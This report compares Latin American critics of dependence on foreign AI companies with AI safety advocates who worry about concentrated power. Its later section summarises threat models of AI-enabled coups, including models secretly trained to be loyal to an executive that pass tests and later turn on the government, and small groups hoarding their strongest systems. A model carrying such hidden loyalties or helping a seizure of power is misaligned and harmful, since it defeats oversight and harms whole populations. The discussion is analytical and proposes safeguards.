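# Concentrated power in foreign AI companies: do Latin American sovereignty critics and AI safety advocates share a cause?

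## Two debates about the same few companies

A few companies, most of them in the United States, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and own much of the hardware that runs them. Two groups object to this concentration. Sovereignty critics are Latin American scholars, activists and officials who complain that the region depends on foreign technology companies over which it has little say. AI safety advocates work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and many of them fear that the same companies could gain power nobody can check, or lose control of what they build. Few writers have directly examined whether the two groups share a cause.

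### Who they are and what they mean by risk

Sovereignty critics write mostly in Spanish and Portuguese, in newspaper columns, academic journals, reports by digital-rights groups and the documents of regional bodies. Some hold high office, including Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who has criticised big technology companies in speeches. They usually use "risk" to mean dependence. A ministry or hospital network comes to rely on storage, software and models that a foreign firm owns, and the firm can then change the terms. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes the same point in *The AI Balance of Power*, warning that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or content moderation.

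The positive ideal is digital sovereignty, a country's practical ability to decide who builds, runs and governs the digital systems it relies on, and how. Marco Llinás, an official at ECLAC, the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, gave a mild version of it in December 2026, when the region's governments adopted a joint digital and AI agenda in São Paulo. In 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), he asks for countries to make informed purchases, use several suppliers instead of one, and have some room to manage the data in the data centres they host. Okolo and Raji (2026) give a harsher version in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, arguing that countries across Africa, Asia, Oceania, the Caribbean and Latin America have to adopt systems built for other people's circumstances. They call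 this pattern a contemporary form of technological colonialism.

AI safety advocates write mostly in English, in preprints, research institute reports and web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They work in universities and nonprofits, but also inside the AI companies, which makes any alliance with sovereignty critics awkward. They usually use "risk" to mean an enormous disaster of uncertain probability. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. Another is a seizure of power by whoever commands the systems. Segal, who does not write as a safety advocate, also describes how companies that built a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI better than humans in every field, could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to take power.

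Sovereignty critics worry about harm that is already under way and would continue even if every model worked as advertised, while safety advocates worry mostly about future harm that would fall on Americans as much as on Brazilians. The two groups occasionally use the same language. Soto, Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025*, ask for rigorous tests of AI systems' security and their "alignment with human objectives", a phrase from safety research. But their stated reason is to improve public and private decision-making, not to prevent catastrophe.

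### How concentrated the industry is

In the AI industry, "compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models at a given time. Segal names three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as the largest engines of AI innovation.

Nvidia, the leading designer of the chips at the bottom of the stack, is also American. Segal puts the United States at about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of the specialised chips that train and run models) and China at 15%, though these figures are from May 2025 and may be out of date. Even projects meant to reduce dependence on American hardware can rely on it. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the Japanese initiative Noetra, which is building national models for robotics, plans to run on some 27,500 Nvidia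 chips and so remains exposed to US jurisdiction. But the American industry could not work without the lithography machines, wafers and high-bandwidth memory that European, Japanese and South Korean firms supply.

Cloud companies rent out computing in their own data centres. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports estimates by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, which together made up about 61% of the $168 billion spent that quarter. Their joint share had risen slowly from 61% in 2023 to 63% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). It then fell back over the next year, while the market grew by 55%. Some of the newcomers are also frontier developers, including SpaceX, which bought the AI company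 xAI and has 3% of the market, and Anthropic, which has 2%.

Shares of spending are a poor guide to who owns the buildings. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) covers the data centres of 21 large cloud and internet companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 57% of the group's capacity.

The easiest way to count models is to use the list of "notable" ones kept by the research group Epoch AI. Brookings cites South Korean government figures drawn from that list, which show 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean in 2025. Segal gives 40 American, 15 Chinese and three European for 2024. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", and a count gives a modest model the same weight as the best in the world, so these figures probably make the group of top developers look larger than it is.

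Funding is the most unequal layer of the AI industry. Brookings, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that private AI investment in 2025 approached $286 billion in the United States, compared with $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

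### Why "Northern" mostly means American

Critics often speak of Northern or Western companies. Okolo and Raji place the decisive assets in the West, particularly the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, with China as "a notable exception". By the figures above, "the West" here mostly means the United States. Europe is itself a customer of American companies. Its best-known model developer, the French company Mistral, increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware and Microsoft's financing, according to Brookings.

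Foreign-policy writers call Europe, Japan and South Korea middle powers in AI, meaning states that have diplomatic or economic weight but do not lead in frontier AI. Segal's list also includes India and the Gulf states. It includes no Latin American country, though Brazil and Mexico seem to meet the definition.

China fits the North–South picture badly. Few people would count it as part of the North, yet for a buyer in Lima or Bogotá a Chinese supplier is as foreign as an American one. Chinese firms are a distant second in cloud services, where the largest of them, Alibaba, has 4% of the world market. They matter more as suppliers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost very little to obtain, and some people see them as a way to avoid relying on the American companies.

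### One way to measure concentration

Economists and competition authorities often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The recipe is to take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. The shares that Haranas reports for cloud infrastructure work out as follows.

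| Firms | Share of each | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle, Alibaba | 4% | 32 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | 2% | 12 |
| Twelve others | about 1% | 12 |
| Total | about 90% | 1,358 |

The remaining tenth of the market belongs to firms with less than 1% each, which can add at most ten points. The index is therefore roughly 1,360, give or take a few dozen points for rounding. Dividing 10,000 by that number gives 7.4, so the cloud market is about as concentrated as one with seven equal competitors. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The cloud market is below that threshold and becoming less concentrated, as the three leaders now contribute 1,293 points, down from 1,410 a year earlier.

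This result is more reassuring than either group of critics would expect, partly because of the market chosen. A worldwide total doesn't show which countries have only one or two providers, and general cloud spending includes ordinary file storage as well as the newest AI chips. The main reason, though, is that neither group is chiefly worried about what the index measures.

### Latin America's share

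In September 2026 the Spanish news agency EFE opened a story on digital sovereignty with two figures. Latin America and the Caribbean make 14% of the world's visits to AI services and receive 1.12% of the world's investment in AI. ABC Color's *Avance de la IA impulsa debate sobre soberanía digital* (2026), the version in a Paraguayan newspaper, credits both to the 2025 edition of ILIA, an index that ECLAC and Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) have published since 2023. (The index has its own ties to the industry: the acknowledgements thank staff at Google and Amazon Web Services for their support.)

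The investment figure comes from the index, where Soto and colleagues give it for the 19 countries they cover and set it beside the region's 6.6% of world GDP and 8.8% of world population. On those numbers, the region attracts about a sixth of the investment its share of GDP would predict. A foreword to the same document, however, puts the shortfall at a factor of four, based on a separate ECLAC study. ECLAC presented the 14% as its own estimate when it launched the index in October 2025. RedCLARA's *Latin America and the Caribbean accelerate the adoption of artificial intelligence*, which reproduces ECLAC's text, puts the region's share of the world's internet users at 11%. So its people use AI services somewhat more than their share of internet users would suggest.

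The 14% figure counts visits to chatbots, while the 1.12% figure counts money invested in companies and projects. The gap shows that the region uses far more AI than it finances, but this alone doesn't make it dangerously dependent. Many countries fly a great deal without building aircraft, and few people see that as a problem. The danger depends on what happens when a supplier refuses to provide service.

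The 2026 edition of the index, published in October, shows that business use of AI is limited. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reports that 27.6% of large companies have adopted AI, compared with 12.8% of medium-sized companies and 6.8% of small ones. Brazil has 92% of the region's processing capacity, and Germany's is 29 times as large. About 85% of the countries have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have given theirs a budget, as El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) also reports. At the launch, ECLAC and CENIA urged governments to pool their efforts to avoid depending on the technology giants.

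Not everyone there thought the region was short of computing infrastructure. Raúl Katz, a telecommunications economist formerly at Columbia University, judged that it has enough for the inference it will need until about the end of the decade. Inference means running finished models, which takes far less equipment at any one site than training a frontier model. A country could have enough compute by Katz's standard and still have no prospect of building a frontier model.

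*Gobernar la IA que no fabricamos* (Jiménez Londoño, 2026), a column in the Colombian business newspaper La República, cites Synergy Research for the claim that 20 markets hold 60% of the world's large-scale cloud capacity and that none is in Latin America. The original source, Synergy's data-centre ranking of August 2026, supports the claim, with 15 of the 20 markets in the United States, four in the Asia-Pacific region and one, Dublin, in Europe. However, Synergy counted the data centres of social media, e-commerce and gaming companies as well as those of cloud providers. The next 20 markets, more of them outside the United States, hold another 19%, so a place missing from the top 20 may still have substantial capacity.

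The ranking also counts buildings by location, regardless of who owns them. If Amazon doubled its data centres around São Paulo, Brazil would rise in the ranking even though Brazilians would control no more than before. Soto and colleagues count almost $200 million of public investment in the region's data centres in 2025, and more than $8 billion in announced private investment over the next ten years. At their 2026 rate, the five American companies spend $8 billion in a little over four days.

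### Three things "concentration" can mean

Both groups of critics say that AI is too concentrated, but "concentrated" can refer to at least three different complaints: a few firms have large market shares, one country depends on another country's firms, or somebody controls decisions that nobody else can check. The rest of this report treats these complaints separately because solving one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

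The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how concentrated market share is. If a court split Amazon's cloud business into five equal companies, the index would fall from about 1,360 to about 820, which would be a success for competition policy. But a Chilean ministry that rents its servers from Amazon would still be renting them from an American company, under the same American law.

Measuring dependence on a country means adding up the shares in the table by the firms' home country, which gives American companies at least 79% of the world cloud market and Chinese companies about 10%. Squaring those totals, as though each country were a single firm, gives an index above 6,300. This calculation is crude, since American companies compete with one another, and it makes sense only so far as one government can act on all of them. Sometimes a government can act abruptly, and regardless of a company's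 market share. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

Safety advocates use "power concentration" to mean that a small group gains the ability to make decisions that others cannot check. No market statistic measures this. A laboratory that kept a far stronger model for its own use might be the most powerful company in the world, even though the model would have no market share. Segal observes that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, and that even the United States has not settled whether firms or the state should govern AI. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over this question in late 2025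 and early 2026, when they disagreed about using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Independence from foreign firms does not settle that question either. A Latin American government could build a national AI company, move every public service onto it and no longer depend on Californian firms, while the company's managers, or the president who appointed them, answered to no court, legislature or regulator. A sovereignty critic who cares only about foreign control could call that a success, but a safety advocate would see the same unaccountable power they objected to in the foreign firms.

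## The sovereignty critics' case against dependence on foreign AI companies

Sovereignty critics object that dependence on American AI companies gives the supplier, and the state whose laws it obeys, leverage over decisions that voters thought they had given to their own officials. They mostly accept that the companies sell good products. President Lula made the argument at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. Planalto's *Mission to India* (2026), the Brazilian presidency's official page on the trip, quotes him as saying, "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination". In the translation quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, he also complained that a few conglomerates were appropriating the data of citizens, companies and public bodies "without equivalent return in value generation and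 income in our territories".

According to ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*, Lula credited AI with gains in industry, medicine and public services, so he was not attacking the technology itself. He wanted the United Nations to govern it because no smaller forum includes everyone.

Lula returned to the theme in Manila on 15 November 2026, before the leaders of the South-East Asian association ASEAN. Sputnik Brasil's *Lula critica o poder das big techs e tarifas injustas na cúpula* (2026) quotes him as saying that the designs of big technology companies "cannot override the sovereignty of states and the rights of citizens". Sanabia (2026), in *Lula defiende orden multipolar y cooperación en cumbre de Asean*, paraphrases the same passage. Both reports come from state outlets, one Russian and one Cuban, that have their own reasons to like a speech against American companies,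 but the Brazilian newspaper O Tempo put the same message in its headline, *Nas Filipinas, Lula diz que concentração das big techs ameaça soberania* (2026). As reported, the passage was about technology companies in general, and Lula's example was the protection of children online. He will be in a position to act on it, since Xinhua's *Lula re-elected Brazilian president in runoff* (2026) reports that he won on 25 October with 51.78% of the valid votes and starts a new four-year term on 5 January 2027.

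The argument is much older than AI. From the late 1940s, Raúl Prebisch and other economists at ECLAC held that countries exporting raw materials and importing manufactures would fall behind, because raw materials tended to lose value relative to manufactures. Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto added, in *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969), that dependence lasts partly because some people inside the dependent country profit from it. In Manila, Lula applied Prebisch's idea to mining, and his complaint about data is similar. According to Sanabia, he welcomed foreign investment in Brazil's critical minerals but said he would not allow anyone to exploit them without adding value inside the country.

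### Data, and what companies make from it

The best-known version of the data argument comes from Ulises Mejias, a Mexican-born communication scholar, and the British sociologist Nick Couldry. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they argue that technology companies now take the record of daily life (where people go, what they buy, whom they write to) as colonial powers took land, minerals and labour, and treat it as a free raw material. They call this data colonialism. They claim that it serves the same function as the earlier colonialism, not that it is equally violent, and they count China as a second centre of the new system alongside the United States.

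Paola Ricaurte, who teaches at the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, is more concerned with knowledge. In her article *Data Epistemologies, The Coloniality of Power, and Resistance* (2019), she argues that describing society through data imposes one way of understanding it and pushes out others. In *Caught in the AI crossfire*, an essay in Modern Diplomacy, the consultant Guilherme Schneider gives a modest example: even without censorship or intent, translation and writing tools could under-represent Indigenous languages or describe the region's politics in imported categories.

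The obvious weakness of the comparison with mining is that it doesn't show what the region has lost. Spain's silver shipments left Potosí with less silver, but a hospital still has all its records after a company copies them.

In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021), Cecilia Rikap, an Argentine economist at University College London, describes "intellectual monopolies", companies that dominate by continually renewing their exclusive control of knowledge and data. Universities, start-ups and public laboratories produce much of this knowledge, but the leading company organises the network and turns the results into something only it can fully use. For example, a university in Buenos Aires might publish a method for reading chest scans, which a cloud company then combines with its own data and compute to sell a service to Argentine hospitals. The company earns the revenue and learns from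 running the service, which puts it in a better position to build the next one. On Rikap's account, the region loses the chance to learn by doing, and the loss grows with each new service.

Lula's phrase "without equivalent return" is harder to defend as a measurement, because nobody publishes a price for a country's data and people do get something back, often a free chatbot. Critics also disagree about whether companies should have less of the region's data or more. In *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?* (2026), Maia Levy Daniel, a technology-policy specialist affiliated with the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina, suggests that the institutions behind Latam-GPT, a regional language model built on Meta's Llama, could press frontier companies to train on their curated collection of regional texts. Levy Daniel thinks this might do more for the region than building a model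 that few people will choose over the leading ones. The proposal is compatible with Lula's complaint only if the real objection is that the region has no say in the terms on which companies use its data.

### Public services on rented systems

Relying on foreign companies to run government systems is a more worrying part of the case than losing out on data. A government that runs its police or power grid on a foreign company's system can lose control of what it does from day to day, whereas losing out on data leaves it poorer than it might have been.

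In Modern Diplomacy, Schneider imagines a city that buys cameras, facial recognition and crime-prediction software from a Chinese or Western consortium, which also provides credit. At first the purchase looks like a success, with heat maps, dashboards and faster responses. Then the police begin to allocate patrols according to the vendor's algorithm. When civil-society groups ask about false matches or political surveillance, officials answer that the code is a trade secret. By then the city can't challenge the system without risking its financing, technical support and updates. Schneider also imagines a country that uses a foreign cloud to optimise its ports, grid or soy exports, then loses access to updates during a diplomatic dispute.

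In *Qué debe aprender Colombia de Brasil en materia de soberanía tecnológica*, Arias Rivera (2026) imagines a similar case in defence. An AI program at a border command post combines radar, camera and satellite data and recommends a strike within seconds. Officers can accept or refuse, so a human is formally in charge. But the program runs on a foreign company's servers, and no Colombian judge can examine how it reached its recommendation. Arias Rivera concludes that laws against autonomous killing have no practical effect if the army buys its systems as a closed package.

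These cases are hypothetical, and they combine two problems with different remedies, secrecy and the difficulty of enforcement abroad. Domestic suppliers can also keep their systems secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld a sentence although the judge had seen a risk score whose formula an American vendor kept secret. A buyer can deal with secrecy by insisting, before signing the contract, on a right to inspect the system. Enforcement is harder against a foreign supplier because a Colombian court can send officers to a Bogotá office but not to a data centre in Virginia.

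An inspection right does not help if the supplier stops the service. To guard against that, a government needs a second supplier or a copy of the system it can run itself. The closest real example is Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 under US export controls, which showed that a cut-off can come suddenly and affect customers who had no part in the dispute.

### Prices, terms and people

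Most suppliers will never cut anyone off, because they want the money. The everyday form of their power is the ability to worsen the terms a little at a time. Economists call the customer's position lock-in, and the arithmetic is simple. If moving to a rival costs a ministry S, and the ministry expects to use the service for T more years, the present supplier can charge up to about

S / T

more per year than the rival before leaving pays. With invented numbers, a move that costs $12 million and a horizon of four years allow a surcharge of $3 million a year. The ministry would be annoyed but would rationally stay.

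AI probably makes it harder to switch suppliers. Staff learn the habits of one model, other software comes to depend on its output, and an agency that switches has to test everything again. Besides changing its price, a company can retire a model or alter which requests it refuses. A benefits office in Lima then has to adapt to a decision made in San Francisco for reasons unrelated to Peru. A domestic software firm could exploit lock-in just as well, but the critics also object that with a foreign firm the extra payments leave the country and local regulators have less leverage over it.

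The supply of skilled people determines how large S is. At a meeting on digital sovereignty in August 2026, Lula compared young specialists who go abroad with footballers whom Brazilian clubs sell too early. *Lula defende soberania digital* (Abrão, 2026) reports that he promised not to sell the specialists to Real Madrid or Barcelona and to keep them playing for Corinthians, Bragantino and Vasco. Public universities are arguably worse off than the clubs, because they get nothing when an engineer they trained leaves for a foreign laboratory, whereas a club gets a transfer fee. The state also loses people who could have tested a vendor's claims, negotiated the contract or managed a move to another system. Each departure makes leaving the supplier more expensive, so the dependence is self-reinforcing.

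A government could in principle break this cycle through regulation. It could require suppliers to open their systems to auditors, make it easy to move data, or tax foreign platforms to pay for local alternatives. Lula's foreign-policy adviser Celso Amorim argued in June 2026 that states cannot give up the capacity to regulate, according to Brasil 247's *Celso Amorim defende regulação das big techs* (2026). Finally, the critics claim that the United States punishes governments that use this capacity.

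### The tariffs of 2025

Brazil is the test case for the critics' argument. On 9 July 2025 President Donald Trump published a letter to Lula threatening a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. Trump's main grievance was the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, the former president then on trial for plotting a coup. Trump also accused Brazil's Supreme Court of secretly ordering American social media companies to censor users, and instructed the US Trade Representative to investigate Brazil's treatment of American digital businesses.

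The investigation opened on 15 July under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs over foreign practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory and harmful to its commerce. It covered six subjects, including ethanol, deforestation and anti-corruption enforcement. In the notice, under digital trade, the Trade Representative objected to a recent ruling that made platforms liable for some of their users' posts, and to limits on sending personal data abroad. The Trade Representative also complained that Brazil favoured the government's electronic payment service. This was plainly Pix, the free instant-payment system that the central bank launched in 2020 and that most Brazilians now use.

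The complaint about Pix supports the critics' case most strongly. Pix is a public alternative to private payment networks, close to what sovereignty critics want for other digital services, and it became a trade grievance because it succeeded. The dispute over the Brazilian content liability ruling offers weaker support, since democracies differ on the subject and an American company could fairly dislike the ruling.

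On 30 July Trump signed an order adding 40 percentage points to an existing 10% tariff. The order exempted nearly 700 products, including aircraft and orange juice, and took effect on 6 August. Later that month he threatened to impose more tariffs on any country with digital taxes or digital-market rules, and to limit exports of American chips to it. Chip limits would directly affect AI, since a country without advanced chips can neither train large models nor run many of them.

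Brazil asked for consultations at the World Trade Organization, offered exporters 30 billion reais in credit, and kept Pix. On 17 September Lula signed the Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, which obliges online services to protect minors, and sent Congress a bill that would let the competition authority impose special duties on the largest platforms. In July he had talked of taxing American digital companies, but the September package included no such tax. He cited the child-protection statute in Manila a year later.

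In November 2025, Trump lifted the extra tariff from coffee, beef and other foods that had become expensive for American shoppers. The US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind the tariff did not authorise it, but the ruling did not affect Section 301, a separate statute. Tariffs remained a problem for Brazil. *Lula chega às Filipinas em busca de ampliar comércio* (Salbert, 2026) presents Lula's November trip to the Philippines as part of a search for other markets because of the tariffs.

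The United States used trade to press Brazil over its digital rules, but the pressure didn't stop Brazil from legislating. The episode is imperfect evidence about AI because the rules concerned social media, personal data and payments, and the United States would probably have imposed some penalty over Bolsonaro's trial even without them.

Canada is a better example of deterrence. Trump broke off trade talks with Ottawa on 27 June 2025 over Canada's digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, while Brazil sends only about an eighth. If this exposure explains the difference in their responses, Mexico and much of Central America have more to fear than Brazil. Deterrence may also be harder to detect there, because a bill dropped on a finance minister's private advice may leave no public record.

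The companies have much less leverage on their own. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X, which had refused to remove accounts or name a legal representative in the country. X gave in, paid its fines and was back online in October. A company that wants Brazilian customers eventually has to obey Brazilian courts. In 2025, however, the companies had the US government's support, which suggests that the critics' problem is at least as much with that government as with the companies.

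### Doesn't every country import?

Economists have long had a good reply to most of this: countries get richer by specialising and trading. Brazil imports much of its fertiliser, and Chile imports nearly all its oil. Few people in either country would prefer to rely on what they could produce at home, and a government that insisted on local AI might give its hospitals a worse diagnostic tool at a higher price. Levy Daniel accepts much of this argument. She writes that full autonomy might be safer and a better cultural fit, but that it is extremely costly. She points to researchers who prefer "strategic interdependence", under which a state chooses deliberately what to own and what to rent or share.

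The critics answer that AI differs from oil because it can shape the state's own decisions. When an AI system ranks benefit claims or suggests which streets to patrol, its developer has already decided what counts as a risk or an error. This concern underlies Modern Diplomacy's warning that core state functions could come to depend on foreign standards and platforms while policy autonomy slowly erodes. A country can also stockpile oil, or run an imported turbine for years after a dispute with its maker, whereas the owner of a hosted model can change it overnight.

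This reply is strong for policing, courts, welfare and defence, where the system helps decide how the state treats people. It is weak for a ministry's spelling checker or a private exporter's stock control, where a bad supplier does mainly financial harm. Critics who treat all dependence on foreign AI as the same therefore overstate their case. A country could rent nine-tenths of its AI abroad and be reasonably safe if the remaining tenth included the decisions that matter most. Identifying those decisions requires the expertise that Lula fears is leaving.

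### Who should own the alternative?

The critics agree far more on the problem than on the remedy. Levy Daniel observes that people have no shared definition of digital sovereignty and use the term for incompatible aims.

One group of critics wants strong national companies. Arias Rivera presents Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, as a model for Colombia, arguing that a state that controls the platform can require its authorities to audit the software inside. Colombia already builds drones, training aircraft and patrol boats, and in this view it should now learn to build and inspect the code. But Embraer lost a sale of Super Tucano aircraft to Venezuela in 2006 because Washington would not license the American components. A national champion can move the dependence further down the supply chain, where it is harder to see. The power to require an audit is also useful only if someone independent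 carries it out.

Lula leans towards a public system. Abrão reports that Lula hopes to build on fields such as agriculture, health and energy, where Brazil has unusual data of its own, rather than compete with the United States or China. His chief complaint in August was that Brazil's own ministries and armed forces hoard information to keep power, making the country a "republic of data owners". He wants to link their records through Serpro and Dataprev, two state-owned technology companies.

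Rikap also favours public provision but is warier of governments. *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024), which she wrote with four colleagues, proposes public-led computing infrastructure, along with search engines and AI models run as a commons. New institutions would govern these, with seats for both civil society and the state. Mejias and Ricaurte, who helped found Tierra Común, a network of activists and scholars, argue that changing the owner is not enough. They would object to a Brazilian company harvesting people's lives for profit just as they object to an American one doing so. *The Politics of AI* (2022), by Fernando Filgueiras, a political scientist at the Federal University of Goiás, examines the technology under both democratic and authoritarian governments in developing countries.

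The critics also disagree about China. In New Delhi Lula warned against a new "Cold War between two powers", according to Tech Policy Press, and he has looked for a counterweight in BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes China. D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* that BRICS members signed a declaration on governing AI at their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, and that Lula said the technology must not be a tool of manipulation "in the hands of millionaires". To a critic who mainly opposes American dominance, Chinese suppliers are useful competition. Schneider sees the same difficulties in a Chinese surveillance package as in a Western one, and Mejias and Couldry would presumably agree.

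The dispute over democratic control is the most serious, because a remedy for foreign dependence could create a new danger at home. Rivalry between ministries that refuse to share records makes it harder for any one official to assemble a complete file on a citizen, even though it is inefficient and the ministries probably guard their records for bad reasons. Combining the records would reduce Brazil's need for foreign suppliers, but it would also remove that obstacle. Brazil's data-protection law and the regulator that enforces it would then have to restrain both Lula and whoever follows him, and the last election was decided by less than four percentage points.

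## The AI safety case against concentrated power and racing

A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to turn up for work and companies to keep paying tax, and all of them can refuse. AI safety advocates who worry about power concentration think advanced AI could remove this check, in old democracies as well as young ones. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, published the fullest introduction to their argument, *Extreme power concentration* (2025). Rose Hadshar, who wrote it, is a researcher at Forethought, a British organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI.

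### Doing without other people's consent

Hadshar starts with the labour that large projects need. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to find those people, pay them and persuade them that the project is at least tolerable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar adds that even a billionaire can only turn money into work slowly, because people have particular skills, large organisations become unwieldy and children take two decades to become adults. The owner of a capable AI system could instead run more copies of it, given enough compute. Most people would then lose their one constant source of leverage, the ability to withhold their labour.

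So far this only moves power from workers to owners, and there are a lot of owners. For a very small group to hold the power, some owners have to pull far ahead of the rest. Hadshar thinks this could happen once AI takes over AI research. If a company's models design better models, which design better ones in turn, a rival that starts six months later may fall further behind. Safety advocates call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. The leader might also keep its best systems for its own use, for commercial reasons or because they are dangerous.

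Most people, including most of today's elite, would lose from such a change and would have strong reason to stop it. Hadshar worries that they won't see it clearly enough or soon enough. Companies may hide what their best models can do, and people may come to rely on AI advisers built by the companies they ought to be watching. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she describes an America that still holds elections, but where party officials choose the candidates with help from biased AI systems, the candidates compete to offer the best handouts, and a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

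Her written profile includes a longer invented story. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates its research, and the US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president later tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the president gives up. Apex's executives never have to seize power, because everyone else relies on their software to understand what is happening.

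*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) calls power concentration "extreme" only when AI gives power to one actor or a small group, they use it to disempower most people, and nobody can afterwards contest or reverse the result. The present is a long way from this. The paper also reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute, but compute is only a means of getting power. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6% of world output, and even that overstates its share, because revenue includes what it pays its suppliers.

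Hadshar considers whether a country or company could get from here to dominance just by growing. The arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose a country starts with half of world output and grows at a continuous rate g, while everyone else grows at r. It reaches 99% after

ln 99 / (g − r)

years. A gap of ten percentage points a year would take about 46 years, and a gap of thirty points about 15. The United States, with roughly a quarter of world output, would have to double its share before the clock started. It would also have to give up some gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. This route looks implausible without a large intelligence explosion.

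### Taking over a government

Hadshar also wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, about people who deliberately seize power. In the simplest route it describes, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally instead of the law. This doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a dominant company. Several competing suppliers could sell the systems if none of them insisted on a safeguard.

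A company executive could do something similar by having a model secretly trained to be loyal to the executive. That model would help build its successor and pass on the loyalty, and an army could then buy systems that pass every test but later turn against the government. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, although 80,000 Hours notes that these are basic and easy to detect. The paper also describes a small group inside a company or government that keeps the strongest systems to itself and uses them for hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion until nobody can resist the group.

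None of these routes requires automating a whole army. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small forces succeed when everyone else believes they have already won, or is too confused or frightened to intervene. A plotter with superior AI might be very good at creating that impression.

Armies usually buy new equipment slowly, which makes Hadshar more worried about how they will adopt AI. An army that delays for years gains no experience in vetting AI, and may then rush to buy it when alarmed by a war or a rival's purchase. If one company is far ahead, its own systems may be the only ones capable of checking its products.

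*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI companies forbid their models to help anyone seize power, audit them for secret loyalties, and share their strongest capabilities with several parties so that no single office has them all. It also recommends that governments set rules for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Most of these measures resemble the way democracies already divide control of money and weapons. They work only if they are adopted before the people they would restrain are strong enough to refuse them.

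Hadshar and Davidson disagree about how much of the danger comes from coups. Hadshar puts more weight on wealth and on the public's ability to understand events, partly because a coup might come at the end of a long decline, when the institutions that today's safeguards protect no longer matter much.

### Losing influence with nobody taking it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI makes their participation unnecessary, without anyone plotting to bring this about. It argues that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, boycott and complain, but mostly because the systems cannot run without them. People overlook how much this dependence matters because it has always existed.

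Wages make up about 60% of American output and consumer spending about 70%. People can buy coffee because thousands of others earn a living growing, shipping and making it, and buyers can pay for it because they have jobs too. If AI does the work, less money goes to workers and businesses have less reason to care what workers want. A manager who objects and keeps humans in charge of decisions will lose business to competitors that let AI decide. In the milder outcome, people stay rich through shares or welfare payments but no longer steer the economy. In the worse one, AI operations bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

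In the worse outcome, it is unclear who would be bidding. Machines don't currently buy land for themselves, and the companies that run them have human shareholders. If that stays true, the demand would still come from humans, though far fewer of them, and the result would be closer to Hadshar's oligarchy than to the disempowerment of everyone. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI labour may be too fast and complex for its owners to supervise, and that some systems might effectively own themselves. Hadshar regards the distinction between the two outcomes as mainly a convenience for analysis.

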